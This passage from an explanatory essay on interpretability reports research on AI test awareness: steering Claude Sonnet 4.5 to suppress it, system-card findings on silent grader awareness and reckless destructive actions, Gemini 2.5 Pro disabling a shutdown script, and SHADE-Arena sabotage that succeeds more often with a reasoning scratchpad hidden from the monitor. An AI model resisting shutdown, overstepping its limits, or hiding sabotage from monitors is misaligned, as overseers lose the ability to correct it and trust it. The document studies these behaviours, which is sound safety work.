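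Suppression also increased misbehaviour in longer conversations in which another AI played the auditor. With the feature for fake or suspicious content suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 trained a model on private user data marked "do not use", while acknowledging that this broke the policy. In most of the additional misbehaviour, Sonnet 4.5 followed harmful instructions or went along with leading scenarios rather than pursuing harmful aims of its own.

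A model might recognise a test from a stilted email, a suspiciously convenient gap in the logging or an unlikely company name, and there could be thousands of such clues. Anthropic was able to suppress much of this recognition without listing the clues, explaining what the model knows, or finding a planner or a goal. One of the directions it used required only two short prompts. This is good evidence that interpretability can be useful even when the only compact thing is a way to change the model's behaviour.

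### What suppression could not establish

Anthropic doesn't know how recognising a test improves Sonnet 4.5's behaviour, but suspects that it makes the model's ethical principles more salient. Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to fool its testers, though it warns that its methods could have missed this.

The directions might also combine recognition of tests with something else, such as a tendency to behave well. Anthropic considers this unlikely because neither the prompts nor the texts that activate the features are about good behaviour, but it can't rule it out. Steering may also have impaired the model's judgment. In the case of the deleted files, the steered model didn't reason about the deletion at all, which is unusual even when a model misbehaves.

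Anthropic tested whether the features matter without steering by collecting 1,000 answers that an earlier version of the model gave to the honeypots. Among the answers that didn't mention a test, the activations of four of these features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance, so most of the variation in misbehaviour must have other causes.

The experiment also doesn't measure how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use. Suppressing a feature for "fake" doesn't make an invented scenario realistic, and the researchers chose the steering strength by trial and error. They could show that test awareness probably accounts for some, but not all, of the improvement over Sonnet 4. Even with the most effective suppression, the final model misbehaved no more than its predecessors in these experiments.

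The same approach doesn't always have this effect. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that suppressing test awareness in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B left its measured rate of self-preservation nearly unchanged. The model may have had little awareness to suppress, since words that indicate it appeared in only 0.8 per cent of its reasoning before steering. Steering the model towards test awareness cut the rate of self-preservation from 56.7 to 39.9 per cent.

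### System cards in 2026

Anthropic continued this kind of measurement in later models. *Evaluation Awareness*, part of a third-party summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. The model also mentioned testing in writing about 30 per cent more often than Claude Opus 4.6 did. Anthropic attributed this increase mainly to more frequent refusals and different phrasing, rather than a large change in how the model reasoned about tests, so counting written remarks alone could have been misleading.

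Section 4a of the summary describes occasional cases in which Mythos Preview considered, without writing it down, how a grader would score its work. The company had also introduced 24 hours of alignment testing before making the model available in its internal agentic tools.

In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic again reports significant rates of test and grading awareness, some of it unspoken, and introduces more detailed measurements. The model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task, and its internals indicate that it knows at the time that they are transgressive. This evidence can help Anthropic distinguish a mistake from a knowing violation, even if the company can't explain how the model decides to act.

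So far, these uses are mostly alarms and debugging aids. They make behavioural tests easier to interpret, but they don't guarantee that the tests have found every danger.

### Reading the plan in words

When a model writes out a plan in its chain of thought, developers can read it without first finding a planner inside the model. Google DeepMind's team used only text to diagnose why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. The model's reasoning suggested that it was confused because it couldn't both finish its maths problems and accept being shut down. When the researchers stated that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied.

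Written reasoning may also help catch deliberate sabotage. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a secret harmful task without a monitor noticing. According to *Section 4b* of the summary, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 4 to 5 per cent of attempts with ordinary extended reasoning, and in 13.8 per cent with a scratchpad hidden from the monitor. The difference suggests monitors catch more sabotage when they can see the model's reasoning.

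This works only if the model writes down what influences it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) covers an investigation of this in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. The researchers made a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that told the model it was talking to either a real user or an AI evaluator. At the best layer, the probe distinguished benchmark questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. Yet a separate AI judge found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to 1,000 questions from an honesty benchmark.

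The probe's ratings of how test-like the questions were did not reliably predict which ones led a model to mention testing. The correlation stayed below 0.19 in every model and layer, and in four of the six models it was no higher than the highest correlation that random directions produced. Even so, steering towards the evaluation side of the probe made three out of four models mention testing more.

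This is weaker evidence of silent awareness than it may seem, because benchmark questions differ from real conversations in style and the probe may partly detect style. Mentions of testing were also so rare that even a good probe might have predicted them poorly. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment is more informative because it changed the model's behavior. Anthropic said in the same system card that it had no good way to decide when to trust a monitor that reads a model's reasoning.

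Reading the chain of thought can work even if planning isn't compact, and compactness could make it less effective. If a planner is small enough to fit in a forward pass, a model could choose what to do before writing anything, whereas a longer search is more likely to show up in the chain of thought.

### What each position should predict

The people who hold these positions haven't said what they would expect to see if planning were compact, so the predictions in this table are inferences. Here "compact" means both short to describe and confined to few parts.

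| Position | If planning is compact | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Full reverse engineering | Researchers explain planning long before the rest of the network, and much of the explanation applies to later models | Each larger model needs a much longer explanation, even for planning |
| A reliable scan | Scans find most dangerous plans before anyone has listed a billion concepts | Scans find more problems only as the lists of concepts and circuits grow |
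| Pragmatic work | Understanding the planner eventually beats probes and steering on some safety tasks | Simple handles remain the best tools, and each works in a limited range of situations |
| Scepticism | Researchers explain the planner well by itself, though a second danger could still escape them | Each attempt to explain planning draws in more of the network |
| Reading the chain of thought | Models can do more planning without writing it down | Long plans still depend mostly on written steps or some other external memory |

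Whether planning and goal pursuit are compact matters most to anyone who hopes to explain only the safety-relevant parts of a network. Pragmatic work can use handles on a network's behavior in either case, so the answer matters least there.

The sceptics in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* suggested an experiment that could be adapted to test this. Researchers would choose a task that a large model does far better than a small one, work out how the large model does it, and add that explanation to the small model. The explanation would pass if it closed 80 per cent of the gap in performance. The sceptics expected such attempts to fail, and Nanda was only cautiously hopeful.

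To test planning, researchers could choose a subject that both models know well, so that the large model's main advantage is its ability to plan. If planning is compact, a short addition to the smaller model should close most of the gap, but if the large model's advantage comes from thousands of special-purpose heuristics, the researchers will have to add those too.
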